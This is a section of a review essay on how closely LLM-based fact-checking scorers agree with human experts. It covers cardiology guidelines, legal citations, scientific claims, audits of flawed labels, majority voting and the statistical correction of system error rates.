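### Claims about heart guidelines

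The results look much worse in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026). GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about the European Society of Cardiology guidelines from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, split the answers into single claims, compared each claim with five passages that a search component had found in the guidelines, and marked it as supported, refuted or unverifiable.

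Masimov and colleagues checked all 606 refutations by hand.

| What the check found | Refuted claims |
|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 |
| The claim agrees with the guideline, so the scorer was wrong | 235 |
| Another source confirms the claim, and the guideline does not contradict it | 50 |
| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 |

Only 47% of the scorer's refutations were real errors, and the share ranged from 45% to 51% across four ways of searching the guidelines. A practising internist confirmed the real errors but did not review the 235 refutations that the researchers attributed to mistakes by the scorer, so the true share could be somewhat higher.

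The figure is less serious than it seems because errors were rare. The internist also reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing any model's verdict and found five wrong. That sample deliberately included claims that a second model had disputed. After correcting for this, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 of 14,274.

The paper does not calculate the scorer's overall performance, but combining the accepted and refuted claims gives a rough estimate. The scorer caught 284 of about 736 errors (39%) and wrongly refuted 322 of about 14,100 correct claims (2.3%). Its kappa would be about 0.40. The number of missed errors could be anywhere from 95 to 963, so the share caught could range from 23% to 75%, and kappa from 0.27 to 0.56.

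The Mayo Clinic judge wrongly rejected 5.4% of correct responses, more than twice the cardiology scorer's rate. Its rejections were mostly right because 28% of the responses it judged were bad. If only 5% had been bad, as in the cardiology study, just 47% of its rejections would have been right, and someone who read only the rejected claims would have found the two scorers equally unreliable. But the Mayo Clinic judge caught 90% of the errors in its study, while the cardiology scorer probably missed most of those in its own.

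The errors it missed were small. One claim it accepted defined a type of fast heart rhythm as at least 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. Another upgraded a recommendation to the strongest class.

Improving the search by using smaller chunks, limited to the right guideline and section, raised the share of real errors among refutations only from 45% to 51%. Using a stronger model helped more. Given the same passages, GPT-5.4 repeated 234 of the 284 correct refutations but only 113 of the 235 that the researchers considered mistakes. If a claim counted as refuted only when both models refuted it, 61% of refutations would be real errors. Many of the mistakes therefore came from how GPT-4.1 mini interpreted the passages rather than from the search.

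*Verifiable by Construction* is a useful comparison because its claims also come from questions about heart disease and diabetes guidelines, in this case American ones. Its judge receives the question, the claim and the exact quotation offered as evidence, and assigns one of four defined verdicts without searching. The judge's kappas with two annotators were above 0.8.

The narrower task makes agreement easier, but its result can mislead. Claude Opus 5 attached exact quotations to 98% of its claims, but the judge rated only 37% as fully supported by those quotations. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share rose to 85%. The 37% figure would therefore give the wrong answer to a clinician who wants to know whether the guideline supports a claim, however reliably people and the judge agreed on it.

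### Looking for any medical error

An automatic judge may also have to determine what counts as an error. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) collected 131 cases in which reviewers had found errors and 129 near-ideal answers vetted by physicians. Their detector ran separate checks for false facts, bad citations, faulty reasoning, unsafe advice and other problems. Its kappa with the human labels was 0.64 using GPT models and 0.37 using Claude models. Because the two classes are almost equal in size, these figures correspond to accuracies of about 82% and 68%.

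Even 0.64 may overstate performance, because the flawed and near-ideal answers came from different collections and a detector could tell them apart partly by style. The prompts may also have suited GPT better than Claude.

The same researchers got much better results from a narrower task. They used GPT-4.1 to judge whether an answer met one specific criterion, such as referring the patient to an emergency department. Its verdicts matched the physicians' final verdict on 189 of 197 items, and the two physicians agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.90. Pan and colleagues had already removed criteria without a clear line between pass and fail. Switching from GPT to Claude made little difference here, since the two model families' verdicts agreed with a kappa of 0.84. The choice of model seems to matter more when the task doesn't specify what to look for.

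*When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, a 2026 study of biomedical claim checking, also found that agreement depended heavily on the judge. Two people and two language models rated a system's output. One model agreed very little with either person about whether the system's verdicts were correct. When the four raters judged how well the evidence supported a verdict, at least three gave the same rating in only 45% of cases.

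### Scores, comparisons and error flags

The form of the verdict can also change the result. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six open-weight models on German texts from a university hospital in Essen. Experts had scored some texts from 1 to 5 on several qualities, compared others in pairs and chosen the better one, and marked serious errors in the rest.

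The table uses Gwet's coefficient, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does, but makes a smaller correction than kappa when one label is much more common than the others. The last column gives the range across models and prompts.

| Format | Texts | Experts with each other | Models with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 5 | 105 summaries of clinical reports | 0.96 | 0.62–0.87 |
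| Score from 1 to 5 | 97 summaries of nursing records | 0.80 | 0.69–0.86 |
| Better of two | 35 pairs of discharge summaries | 0.78 | 0.20–0.50 |
| Error or no error | 710 passages from letters to cancer patients | 0.89 | 0.52–0.88 |

Models agreed with experts least when comparing two texts. One reason is that the order of the texts affected their choices. Depending on the model, 17% to 34% of choices changed when the two summaries swapped places. All the models also tended to choose the AI-written summary, whereas the experts preferred the human-written one 85% of the time.

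The high figures for the other formats are partly misleading. The coefficient can be high even when many scores on the 1-to-5 scale are slightly off. Pakull and colleagues found that one of the models that agreed best with the experts still gave a different score in 57% of cases. Agreement was also below average for the two qualities closest to factuality and attribution. In the nursing summaries, the coefficient was 0.45 to 0.68 for accuracy and 0.51 to 0.71 for citing sources, but above 0.9 for qualities such as clear organisation.

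For error flags, a scorer can have a high Gwet coefficient and still miss serious errors, the failure that matters most. If 10% of passages contain a serious error and a scorer flags none, it agrees with the experts on 90% of passages and has a Gwet coefficient of 0.89, although its kappa is 0. In the actual test, the models caught between 13% and 90% of serious errors. The model that caught 90% had the lowest coefficient, 0.52, because it also raised many false alarms.

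Each format used different texts, so the table can't show how much of the variation comes from the format itself. The discharge summaries may have been harder to judge. The swapped-order test does not have this problem because it changed only the positions of the texts.

### Citations in legal research

*LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies citations in Chinese legal research reports written by AI systems. For each citation, its scorer checks whether the law or case exists, whether the report describes it faithfully, including its conditions and exceptions, and whether it supports the particular claim it is cited for. One report failed the first check because it cited a "Public Data Management Regulation" that the scorer could not find in any legal source.

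An experienced legal researcher labelled a sample of citations, and a second researcher checked the same statutes and other rules. The average kappa between the scorer and the first researcher was 0.82.

| | Scorer and first expert | Same label | Two experts | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutes: existence | 0.84 | 98.8% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Statutes: fidelity | 0.84 | 87.6% | 0.73 | 79.6% |
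| Statutes: applicability | 0.80 | 86.3% | 0.83 | 88.2% |
| Cases: existence | 0.73 | 86.9% | – | – |
| Cases: fidelity | 0.80 | 87.7% | – | – |
| Cases: applicability | 0.92 | 95.5% | – | – |

Overall, agreement was higher for applicability than for fidelity, even though judging applicability requires legal reasoning as well as careful reading. The scorer's kappa was slightly lower for applicability than for fidelity on statutes but clearly higher on cases. For statutes and cases together, the scorer matched the expert on 88.6% of applicability labels and 87.6% of fidelity labels. The two experts also agreed with each other more often on applicability. They may have found it harder to decide whether an omitted condition was minor or important than whether the source supported the claim.

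The lowest kappa, 0.73, was for whether a case exists. The scorer checks this by searching legal databases for the judgment, so it marks a real case as non-existent if the databases don't include it.

The scorer's fidelity judgements agreed with the first expert's more closely than the second expert's did, probably because the first expert had led the work on the labelling rules. The researchers had also adjusted the prompts on a separate pilot set. They therefore describe the result as agreement with their protocol, not with objective legal truth.

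Agreement was much lower on a less settled legal question. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) examines software that picks out passages to explain the predicted outcomes of cases before the European Court of Human Rights. Language models judged whether the passages were sufficient, and most reached a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4 with a legal expert, even when given examples of that expert's reasoning. These figures are very uncertain because they are based on one expert and 30 documents.

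### Scientific claims

Abu Ahmad and colleagues also had ten annotators, two in each of five fields, check 958 claims from AI-written paragraphs on 50 scientific topics. Most had a master's or doctorate in their field, but three had only a bachelor's degree, so not all would count as experts by ExpertQA's standard. The annotators first decided whether a claim was a scientific statement worth checking, then whether a survey paper and a set of web search results supported it.

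The annotators' kappa with each other on whether a claim was supported was 0.30. Their kappa with VeriScore was 0.27, and with OpenFActScore it was 0.05. VeriScore had an advantage because the annotators mainly used the search results it had retrieved.

Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was highest in the life sciences (0.57) and lowest in the humanities (0.06). Kappa was low in the humanities because one label was much more common than the other, so chance alone would have produced about 71% agreement. The annotators there gave the same verdict on 73% of claims, slightly more than the 72% for all fields. The humanities claims are therefore very weak evidence of whether people can agree on facts in that field.

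Some claims were too vague to judge reliably. One was that silver nanoparticles provide "superior" antibacterial coatings for medical implants, with no indication of what they are superior to. The annotators disagreed about whether this claim was worth checking. They agreed more easily that "Exosomes can carry genetic material" was checkable.

Scientists also disagree about the overall quality of a text. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with advanced training in computer science or AI compared pairs of AI-written research reports. Two participants judging the same pair chose the same report only 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.5 matched an individual participant's choice 68% of the time, but that figure comes from only ten pairs.

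### Do short sources and explicit criteria explain the difference?

One explanation is that agreement is high when the source is short and the criteria are explicit, and low when the scorer must find the evidence or apply professional knowledge. The table compares the main studies, with agreement given as kappa.

| Study | What the scorer judged | Evidence | Experts | Experts with each other | Scorer with experts |
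|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grolleau and colleagues | Presence of key facts | One summary | 7 physicians | 0.67 | 0.75–0.81 |
| Collaco and colleagues | Correct handling of a question | Approved guidance, supplied | 2–3 physicians per answer | Settled by discussion | 0.85 |
| Masimov and colleagues | Truth against guidelines | Five retrieved passages | 1 physician | – | About 0.40 (rough estimate) |
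| Pan and colleagues | Any medical error | The question and answer | Existing labels from reviewers and physicians | – | 0.37–0.64 |
| Li, Xie and colleagues | Existence, fidelity and applicability of citations | Legal databases | 1 legal expert, with a second for statutes | 0.73–1.00 | 0.82 |
| Abu Ahmad and colleagues | Support for scientific claims | Web results or a survey paper | 2 annotators per field | 0.30 | 0.05–0.27 |

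Most of the table fits this pattern. Comparisons within a subject or a single paper are more convincing than the table as a whole because fewer things differ. Judges of claims about heart guidelines did much better with a short quotation and four defined verdicts than with retrieved passages. Pan and colleagues' judges did much better with one explicit criterion than with an open search for errors.

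*Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of LLM judges in healthcare, also concludes that they match clinicians best on objective criteria. In one study it describes, five models judged 1,080 answers to patients' questions. On average, they matched the experts on 98% of answers for agreement with scientific consensus, but on only 70% for how much harm an answer could do and 68% for whether something was missing. However, serious errors were rare in these answers, so a model could have scored well on scientific consensus by approving nearly everything.

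The clearest exception is VeriFact, which the same review covers. It checks statements in hospital summaries against the patient's whole record, so it has to find the evidence itself in a long source. Three clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements. They agreed with each other on 67% to 89% of statements, depending on the type. VeriFact matched their combined verdict on 93% of sentences and 89% of atomic facts. These are raw percentages, and the system had trouble with unsupported statements, so kappa may show weaker agreement. Even so, VeriFact shows that a system can search for evidence and still agree well with experts.

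Automatic metrics can also agree with experts when the task requires professional judgement. The legal scorer did well on applicability, and in MedVAL, GPT-4o and the physicians agreed well on levels of clinical risk.

Explicit criteria did not always help. Pakull and colleagues added the detailed rules from the experts' own training to the models' prompts, and the models' scores from 1 to 5 moved further from the experts'. Worked examples brought three models' scores closer to the experts'. When the models flagged errors, similar rules increased the number of serious errors caught by four models but reduced it for one.

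Written rules may matter less than whether developers have tested and revised them against experts' verdicts. The Mayo Clinic and LegalCiteTrust researchers both did this before their final tests, while Pakull and colleagues gave the models the experts' rules unchanged. Another study in Genovese and colleagues' review suggests the same. Its researchers repeatedly revised a GPT-4o judge's prompt for medical answers, using a clinician's scores on a scale from 0 to 3. The average error fell from 1.20 to 0.94 when they added examples, and to 0.62 when they added scoring guidelines for the subject. That study had only 94 sets of answers and one reviewer. If the researchers measured the error on the same answers they had used to revise the prompt, part of the gain would not carry over to new ones.

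## When scorer and expert disagree, which one is wrong?

Researchers usually measure agreement by treating the expert's verdict as correct, so every disagreement counts as the scorer's mistake. Often the scorer is wrong, for example when it overlooks an incorrect date. But the expert may have missed a sentence in the source, or careful people may disagree about the claim. If such cases are common, low agreement partly reflects faults in the labels, and a scorer trained on those labels will learn the faults too. The re-judged claims from TREC gave some sign of this problem, and several groups have now checked labels directly.

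### An audit of 1,749 labels

Before testing worked examples in prompts, Seo, Han and colleagues audited the labels of their 14 datasets. A language model first removed statements that nobody could check on their own, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept". Another filter removed claims that copied their source too closely. This left 1,749 claims, about half of them labelled supported. The audit then had three steps:

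1. Four language models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged each claim and explained their verdicts. For about 40% of claims, at least one model disagreed with the human label.
2. GPT-4o mini, using three different prompts, checked whether each explanation covered the whole claim, matched its verdict and reasoned soundly. Explanations that passed all three checks left 344 disputed claims.
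3. Two people read each of these claims with its source and the model's explanation. They decided whether the explanation was correct and whether any point in it was debatable.

If both reviewers accepted the explanation and found nothing debatable, the original label counted as wrong. If both rejected it and found nothing debatable, the model counted as wrong. Cases that still met neither condition after a second round to correct slips counted as ambiguous. The reviewers found 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous claims and 68 model errors.

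The models were therefore clearly wrong in only a fifth of the 344 cases, but that share understates their errors, because the second step had already discarded about 350 disputes in which the model's explanation looked faulty. If the models were wrong in all of those, then they were wrong in about 60% of the original disputes, the labels were wrong in 17%, and the other 23% were ambiguous.

Seo, Han and colleagues sorted the ambiguous claims into four main groups:

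- **Context (38%).** The source is incomplete or indirect. It may give only part of a person's name, for example, while the claim gives the full name.
- **Language (30%).** The wording has more than one reasonable reading. After an offensive tweet by the bookmaker Paddy Power, a spokesperson said that it was a joke and "no offense was meant". Readers can disagree about whether this supports the claim that the company apologised.
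- **Knowledge (20%).** The reader needs a fact that is not in the source. One claim mentions the Spanish letter ñ, but the source gives only the phonetic symbol for its sound. The swimming-pool claim, which depends on knowing that calcium carbonate is an alkali, would also belong here.
- **Numbers (10%).** The verdict depends on how much rounding is acceptable, such as 1,000 for 1,000.3.

The sample included 100 claims from ExpertQA, 50 labelled supported and 50 labelled unsupported. The reviewers considered 14 of them ambiguous. After the corrections, 57 were labelled supported and 29 unsupported, so at least seven labels changed from unsupported to supported. Across all 14 datasets, the number of unsupported labels fell by about a fifth, from 873 to 693.

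Changes on this scale could explain much of the apparent ceiling of about 60% on ExpertQA. Suppose a model matched 60 of the 100 original labels, and its 40 disagreements included all 14 ambiguous claims and seven labels that the reviewers reversed. The same verdicts would now match 67 of the remaining 86 labels, or 78%. GPT-4o and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck both had a macro-F1 of 78.8 on the cleaned claims. However, these claims were also easier because the first filter had removed those that were too vague or otherwise impossible to check. In a separate test, that filter removed 63 of 100 ExpertQA claims.

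### The models chose which labels to question

Cleaning the data also changed the ranking of the nine scorers that Seo, Han and colleagues compared. The table shows macro-F1 for the top six, with their ranks in brackets.

| Scorer | Original labels | Cleaned labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) |
| MiniCheck (7 billion) | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) |
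| R1-Qwen 2.5 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68.9 (6) | 81.2 (6) |

MiniCheck fell from second to fifth because its score rose less than those of the larger models. It was only 0.7 points ahead of o1 at first and is now only half a point behind fourth place, but it trails o1 by a more substantial 4.2 points.

A serious objection to this ranking is that the reviewers looked only at labels that a language model had disputed, so they could not find an error that the annotator and all four models had made together. Every correction moved a label towards some model's verdict. This would favour other language models in the ranking, since they tend to make similar judgements, even if the reviewers made no mistakes.

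Removing the ambiguous claims has the same effect. On those 159 claims, with their original labels, o1 had a macro-F1 of 9.4 and MiniCheck 30.9. Seo, Han and colleagues suggest that the scores are low because datasets treat ambiguous cases differently. But inconsistent labels should bring a scorer close to 50, the score expected from guessing. A score as low as 9.4 makes more sense if the claims are in the set because models like o1 disagree with their labels.

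As precautions, Seo, Han and colleagues excluded from the ranking the four models that had flagged the labels, had two people review each claim, and warned against applying the audit's error rate to the full datasets. Still, o1 comes from the same company as two of the excluded models. The reviewers were five of the paper's authors, and they read the model's explanation before deciding. Their instructions encouraged them to ask ChatGPT for help but told them not to trust it fully. At TREC, assessors agreed with GPT-4o more often when they could see its labels, and a persuasive explanation could have a stronger effect.

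Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, avoided this last problem. They combined the verdicts of GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 on 640 examples from four datasets of summaries, dialogue, fact-checking claims and paraphrases. Where the models disagreed with the original label, two of the researchers judged the example without seeing either verdict, and discussed any differences. Between 6% and 21% of the labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. These percentages imply that the label was wrong in about 84 of 182 disputes, or 46%. In disputes where the models were more than 95% confident, the label was wrong over two-thirds of the time.

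Blind reviewers also found many bad labels, but they agreed with the original label slightly more often than with the models. The examples needed little specialist knowledge, so the result may not hold for claims about medicine or law, where an expert can have knowledge that the models lack.

Corrections can also make labels stricter. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares the original labels of RAGTruth, a dataset of answers written from supplied documents, with a revised version. The two differ on 1,546 cases, including 676 where the original annotators marked no error and the revised labels mark at least one. The errors most often added were generalisations that went beyond the evidence, followed by mistakes in numbers or logic.

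### Whole pages and extracts

An expert and a scorer can also disagree because their judgements are based on different text. Li and colleagues sorted by cause 321 errors that GPT-3.5 made on AttributionBench when it reasoned step by step, taking up to 50 from each of the seven datasets.

About 66% of the errors came from overlooked or misread details. In one case, the source described a man as a party leader who "fell out of favor with the regime", and GPT-3.5 accepted the claim that he had become a traitor. In some of these errors, the model instead rejected a supported claim because it failed to summarise the evidence or draw a simple inference from it.

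Another 26.8% came from unequal access to information. The annotators had usually seen the whole web page and the earlier sentences of the answer, whereas the model received only one claim and an extract. An annotator might accept a claim because of a paragraph the model was not given. A label may therefore be right for the page but wrong for the extract, so, as Li and colleagues stress, this does not mean that a quarter of the labels are wrong.

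In one part of this category, 15.6% of the errors, the claim or evidence was ambiguous or needed more information. For example, one extract reported that "Pickler and her partner Derek Hough" had won season 16 of *Dancing with the Stars*, and the claim named Kellie Pickler as the winner. The annotator rejected the claim, presumably because the extract gave only her surname, but GPT-3.5 accepted it, as many readers would.

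In the other 11.2%, the label did not seem to follow from the extract. But the published example shows how hard it is to decide who is wrong. The annotator accepted the claim that Ireland last qualified for the football World Cup in 2002, and GPT-3.5 rejected it. According to the source, Ireland's next possible appearance is in 2026, and its last finals campaign was "24 years earlier". Li and colleagues consider the claim impossible to verify from the extract, but 2026 minus 24 is 2002, so the label was right and GPT-3.5 got the subtraction wrong.

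The percentages are for GPT-3.5, now an old model. A better model should overlook fewer details but still couldn't use a paragraph it isn't given, so missing evidence and doubtful labels would probably cause a larger share of its remaining disagreements.

### Errors that a majority vote hides

A common remedy for doubtful labels is to take the majority verdict of several people, which works well when their mistakes are occasional and unrelated. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), trained annotators were right about 77% of the time individually, but 89% of the time when two of them agreed. A majority verdict is still wrong when most people miss the same error.

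*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) studied 541 chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical professionals, medical trainees and AI researchers read the answers section by section and marked factual errors. All the readers agreed that 1,741 sections contained a claim. In 402 of these sections, some readers marked an error and others did not. All the readers marked an error in only six.

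Cecil and Freedman then asked GPT-5 to look for errors in the same sections. They sent 834 sections, nearly all of them disputed, to two further groups: general practitioners, and fact-checkers who had to find published evidence. Both groups decided that most of these sections contained errors. By their judgement, an individual first reader had found only about 20% of the errors. The medical professionals among the first readers did no better than the others.

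If three readers each independently notice 20% of errors, at least one will notice a given error 49% of the time, but two or more will do so only 10% of the time. A majority vote would therefore discard most of the errors the readers found.

GPT-5 appears much better or worse depending on the choice of reference labels. The table gives precision and recall for finding sections with errors.

| Reference labels | Sections | Precision | Recall |
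|---|---|---|---|
| First readers, where unanimous | 1,339 | 2% | 83% |
| With medical experts' decisions | 1,730 | 90% | 71% |
| With fact-checkers' decisions | 1,688 | 90% | 80% |

Nearly all of GPT-5's warnings look like false alarms when judged against the first set of labels, but nine in ten are correct against either of the other two.

The 90% precision is somewhat inflated, because the experts reviewed sections chosen partly from GPT-5's own warnings and read its comments. The comments were probably not the main influence, since medical experts found an error in 65% of cases before reading any comments and in another 20% afterwards. When Cecil and Freedman reran GPT-5 without sending its new warnings for review, precision fell to about 82%, though some of the apparent false alarms may be real errors that no expert had reviewed. Nobody rechecked the sections where neither the readers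 nor GPT-5 found an error, so the true recall of both could be lower.

Cecil and Freedman also applied the method to MedExpert, an existing dataset in which specialists had marked errors in medical answers. GPT-5 flagged 65 sections that the original annotators had left unmarked, and the new experts found errors in 51 of them. The new experts also reviewed 59 sections in which the annotators had marked an error that GPT-5 missed, and confirmed the error in only 32. Overall, they sided with GPT-5 in 78 of the 124 disagreements. They used a broader definition of error than MedExpert, which concentrates on clinical harm, so not all 78 are mistakes by the original annotators.

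### Experts who disagree

Adding a second expert does not always settle whether the scorer or the first expert is wrong. In Cecil and Freedman's study, two medical experts gave the same verdict on 81% of the sections that both reviewed. But they judged nearly all of these sections wrong, so chance would have produced about 80% agreement. Medical experts and fact-checkers agreed 73% of the time.

Medical experts often disagree with each other. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases about whether a chatbot's answer met a given criterion. In *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (2024), people with biomedical expertise agreed with each other no better than lay people did when checking medical claims (kappa 0.22 and 0.24). When each group's verdicts were combined, the two groups agreed much better (kappa 0.65), which suggests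 that much of the individual disagreement was random.

Other disagreements follow a pattern. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists labelled 50 cases from a benchmark for AI systems used in planning cancer treatment. One matched the benchmark's labels in all 50 cases and the other in 34. The second oncologist recognised 19 of the 20 unsupported cases but used the label "insufficient information" for only one of the ten cases with that label in the benchmark. The paper suggests that one oncologist may have applied the definitions literally while the other followed usual clinical practice. Neither approach is careless, and averaging their labels would not recover a true answer.

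Experts also notice different things from crowd workers. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired experts in seven fields to choose the better of two answers and explain why. The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of 50 explanations, while crowd workers in an earlier study mentioned it in 20 of 50. One expert noticed that an answer wrongly described blood thinners as breaking down clots. The crowd workers mostly checked statements against supplied documents, so they could easily miss an error that the documents didn't cover.

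The comparison is loose, because the two groups judged different questions and the experts' explanations were about three times as long. Still, it is consistent with *Style Over Substance* (2023), where crowd workers rated short answers with several major errors almost as accurate as correct ones, and experts were better at finding the errors.

Xu and colleagues found that their experts still disagreed with each other, with kappas from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. They do not regard this as a failure by either expert, since one may value completeness and another a clear explanation. A majority vote records which answer won but not why, and for a single claim it also hides how close the vote was. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) points out that two of three clinicians agreeing means something very different from all three agreeing, yet both usually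 become the same label.

### What a model learns from one expert's labels

Fine-tuning treats each label as the correct answer for the text the model receives. If the expert accepted a claim based partly on information outside that text, the training example contains an accepted claim with part of its support missing.

Suppose 100 training claims each contain a detail missing from the extract. The expert accepted 70 of them because they found the detail elsewhere on the page or already knew it, and rejected the other 30 because the detail was unsupported. If nothing in the text separates the two groups, the model will agree with the expert most often by accepting all 100. Its agreement rises from 30%, when it rejected all of them, to 70%, but it has not learned which missing details are true and now accepts all 30 unsupported claims.

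This would explain why the TRUE model became much more lenient on ExpertQA after Li and colleagues fine-tuned it, and why thousands of expert labels improved discrimination so little. But the results don't prove it, because other faults in the labels could have the same effect.

The model also learns how lenient the expert is. A scorer trained on the second oncologist's labels would probably almost never assign "insufficient information". It would look accurate on that oncologist's other labels and much worse on the first oncologist's. ExpertQA has hundreds of experts, most of whom judged only a few answers, so a model trained on it learns something closer to their average leniency and cannot adjust to the standard of whichever expert judges a new claim.

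Nahum and colleagues show how much label errors can distort a comparison of models. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model, on the original labels of their four datasets. Its AUROC was 0.84 on the original test labels, the second best of nine models. On the corrected labels, it fell to 0.80, the second worst, while GPT-4's rose from 0.81 to 0.93. GPT-4's gain is partly suspect because GPT-4, unlike DeBERTa, had helped to choose which labels the reviewers checked.

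Nahum and colleagues think that DeBERTa had learned to label too few claims as supported. Among the examples whose labels the reviewers changed, the corrected labels mark 58% of claims as supported, but DeBERTa labelled only 36% as supported. Strictness alone would not lower AUROC, so DeBERTa must also have learned to rank some claims in the same wrong order as the original labels.

Better training data would reduce these problems. Developers can give the model the same pages that the expert read, and ask experts to record any outside fact they relied on. When several experts judge a claim, developers can train the model to predict the share who accepted it instead of a single yes or no.

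Automatic cleaning is cheaper but riskier. Nahum and colleagues reversed training labels when GPT-4 and PaLM 2 confidently disagreed with them, which improved the fine-tuned models by up to 4%, while reversing the same number at random did not help. A confident model is often right about a bad label on general text, but it may be confident about a specialist's claim because it lacks the specialist's knowledge. Reversing the label would then remove the knowledge that the expert was asked to provide.

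## Can an imperfect scorer still be used?

A scorer's mistakes on single claims matter less when a developer wants only a system's error rate or a ranking of systems, because the mistakes can cancel out in the totals. They largely did when GPT-4o ranked the TREC submissions. When they do not cancel out, a small number of expert labels can correct the total without any change to the scorer.

### Error rates of whole systems

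Godbole and Jia compared the scorers' estimates of each system's share of unsupported claims with the human labels. On the interview summaries in TofuEval-MediaSum, GPT-4 Turbo and a small version of MiniCheck have almost the same balanced accuracy (68.5% and 68.8%). For one summarization system, annotators found 19.2% of claims unsupported, while the estimate was 6.3% with GPT-4 Turbo and 31.4% with the small MiniCheck.

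The gap widens when scoring whole summaries, where one failed claim fails the summary. Annotators found an error in 49% of that system's summaries, while GPT-4 Turbo flagged 19% and the small MiniCheck model flagged 79%. False alarms on individual claims add up quickly. If a scorer wrongly flags 10% of supported claims, independently of each other, it will reject 27% of three-claim summaries that contain no errors.

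Such estimates can also mislead people about how much work is left. The lowest error rate of any system on this dataset was 18.6%, but it was 6.3% going by GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts. A developer relying on those verdicts might conclude that the task was nearly solved.

ExpertQA shows the same problem with expert labels. The table gives the share of claims judged unsupported for each of its six systems.

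| System that wrote the answer | Experts | GPT-4 Turbo | MiniCheck (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve-and-read, Google | 11.7% | 8.7% | 16.7% |
| Bing Chat | 16.7% | 34.1% | 44.0% |
| Retrieve-and-read, Sphere | 20.3% | 9.8% | 18.7% |
| Post-hoc, Google | 22.1% | 52.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4 alone | 27.4% | 62.1% | 73.7% |
| Post-hoc, Sphere | 33.5% | 53.8% | 72.8% |

GPT-4 Turbo ranks the systems fairly well, with only two of the 15 pairs in the wrong order, but the sizes of the differences are badly wrong. Experts scored the Sphere retrieve-and-read system and the Google post-hoc system less than two points apart, while GPT-4 Turbo's scores for them differed by 43 points and MiniCheck's by 56. The scorers' bias toward copied wording probably explains much of this discrepancy.

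### Which system is better?

Godbole and Jia report that, averaged over eight datasets, GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26% of pairs of systems and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck misjudged 20%, although their tables for the separate datasets average about 23% for MiniCheck. A pair counts as misjudged if the human labels show a statistically significant difference between the two systems and the scorer's verdicts do not, or the other way round.

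Where the human labels showed a clear difference between two systems, neither scorer rated the worse one significantly higher. The only such reversal in the tables is by the small MiniCheck. Of the 93 pairs, GPT-4 Turbo found a difference that the labels did not show in 14 and missed a difference that they did show in 10. A developer who relied on GPT-4 Turbo would therefore seldom choose a clearly worse system, but would quite often report an improvement that the human labels do not confirm.

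The test is also hard because many of the systems were about equally good and each had few labelled claims. The systems in LFQA differ much more, and GPT-4 Turbo misjudged only one pair in 15 there, while MiniCheck misjudged none.

### Adjusting the count

If a scorer's error rates are known, simple algebra can correct its total. Call the share of unsupported claims that it flags the detection rate, and the share of supported claims that it flags the false-alarm rate. The flagged claims are a mixture of the two:

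flagged rate = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a scorer flags 22% of a system's claims, and it detects 70% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. The true rate of unsupported claims is then (0.22 − 0.10)/(0.70 − 0.10), or 20%. In 1,000 claims, the scorer would flag 140 of the 200 unsupported claims and 80 of the 800 supported ones, for a total of 220.

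Godbole and Jia call this method adjusted counts. Epidemiologists have long used the same formula to correct screening test results, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges. If the flagged rate is lower than the false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number, which researchers usually replace with zero.

The detection rate must be estimated from labelled unsupported claims, and a good system produces very few of them. Suppose 500 labelled claims include only four unsupported ones. A scorer with a true detection rate of 70% will detect at most one of the four about 8% of the time. If it detects one, the estimated detection rate is 25%, and the corrected estimate in the example becomes 0.12/0.15, or 80%, instead of 20%.

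In experiments on RAGTruth, Godbole and Jia measured the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck's error rates on the labelled claims of one system and used them to correct its estimates for five others. For summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, only 0.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's claims were unsupported. Calibrating on that system raised the average error for the other five from 4.5 percentage points to 65.6. When they calibrated on Llama 2 13B, whose error rate was 9.6%, the average error fell from 3.5 points to 1.8. They advise against calibrating on the system with the fewest errors.

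More labels would not always help, because a scorer's error rates can differ from one system to the next. On RAGTruth's texts written from business data, MiniCheck flagged 7% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's claims, so its false-alarm rate there was at most slightly above 7%. It flagged 51% of Llama 2 70B's claims, although only 19.5% of all Llama's claims were unsupported, so its false-alarm rate was at least 39%. A correction calibrated on GPT-3.5 Turbo would estimate that at least 47% of Llama's claims were unsupported, even if the detection rate were measured precisely.

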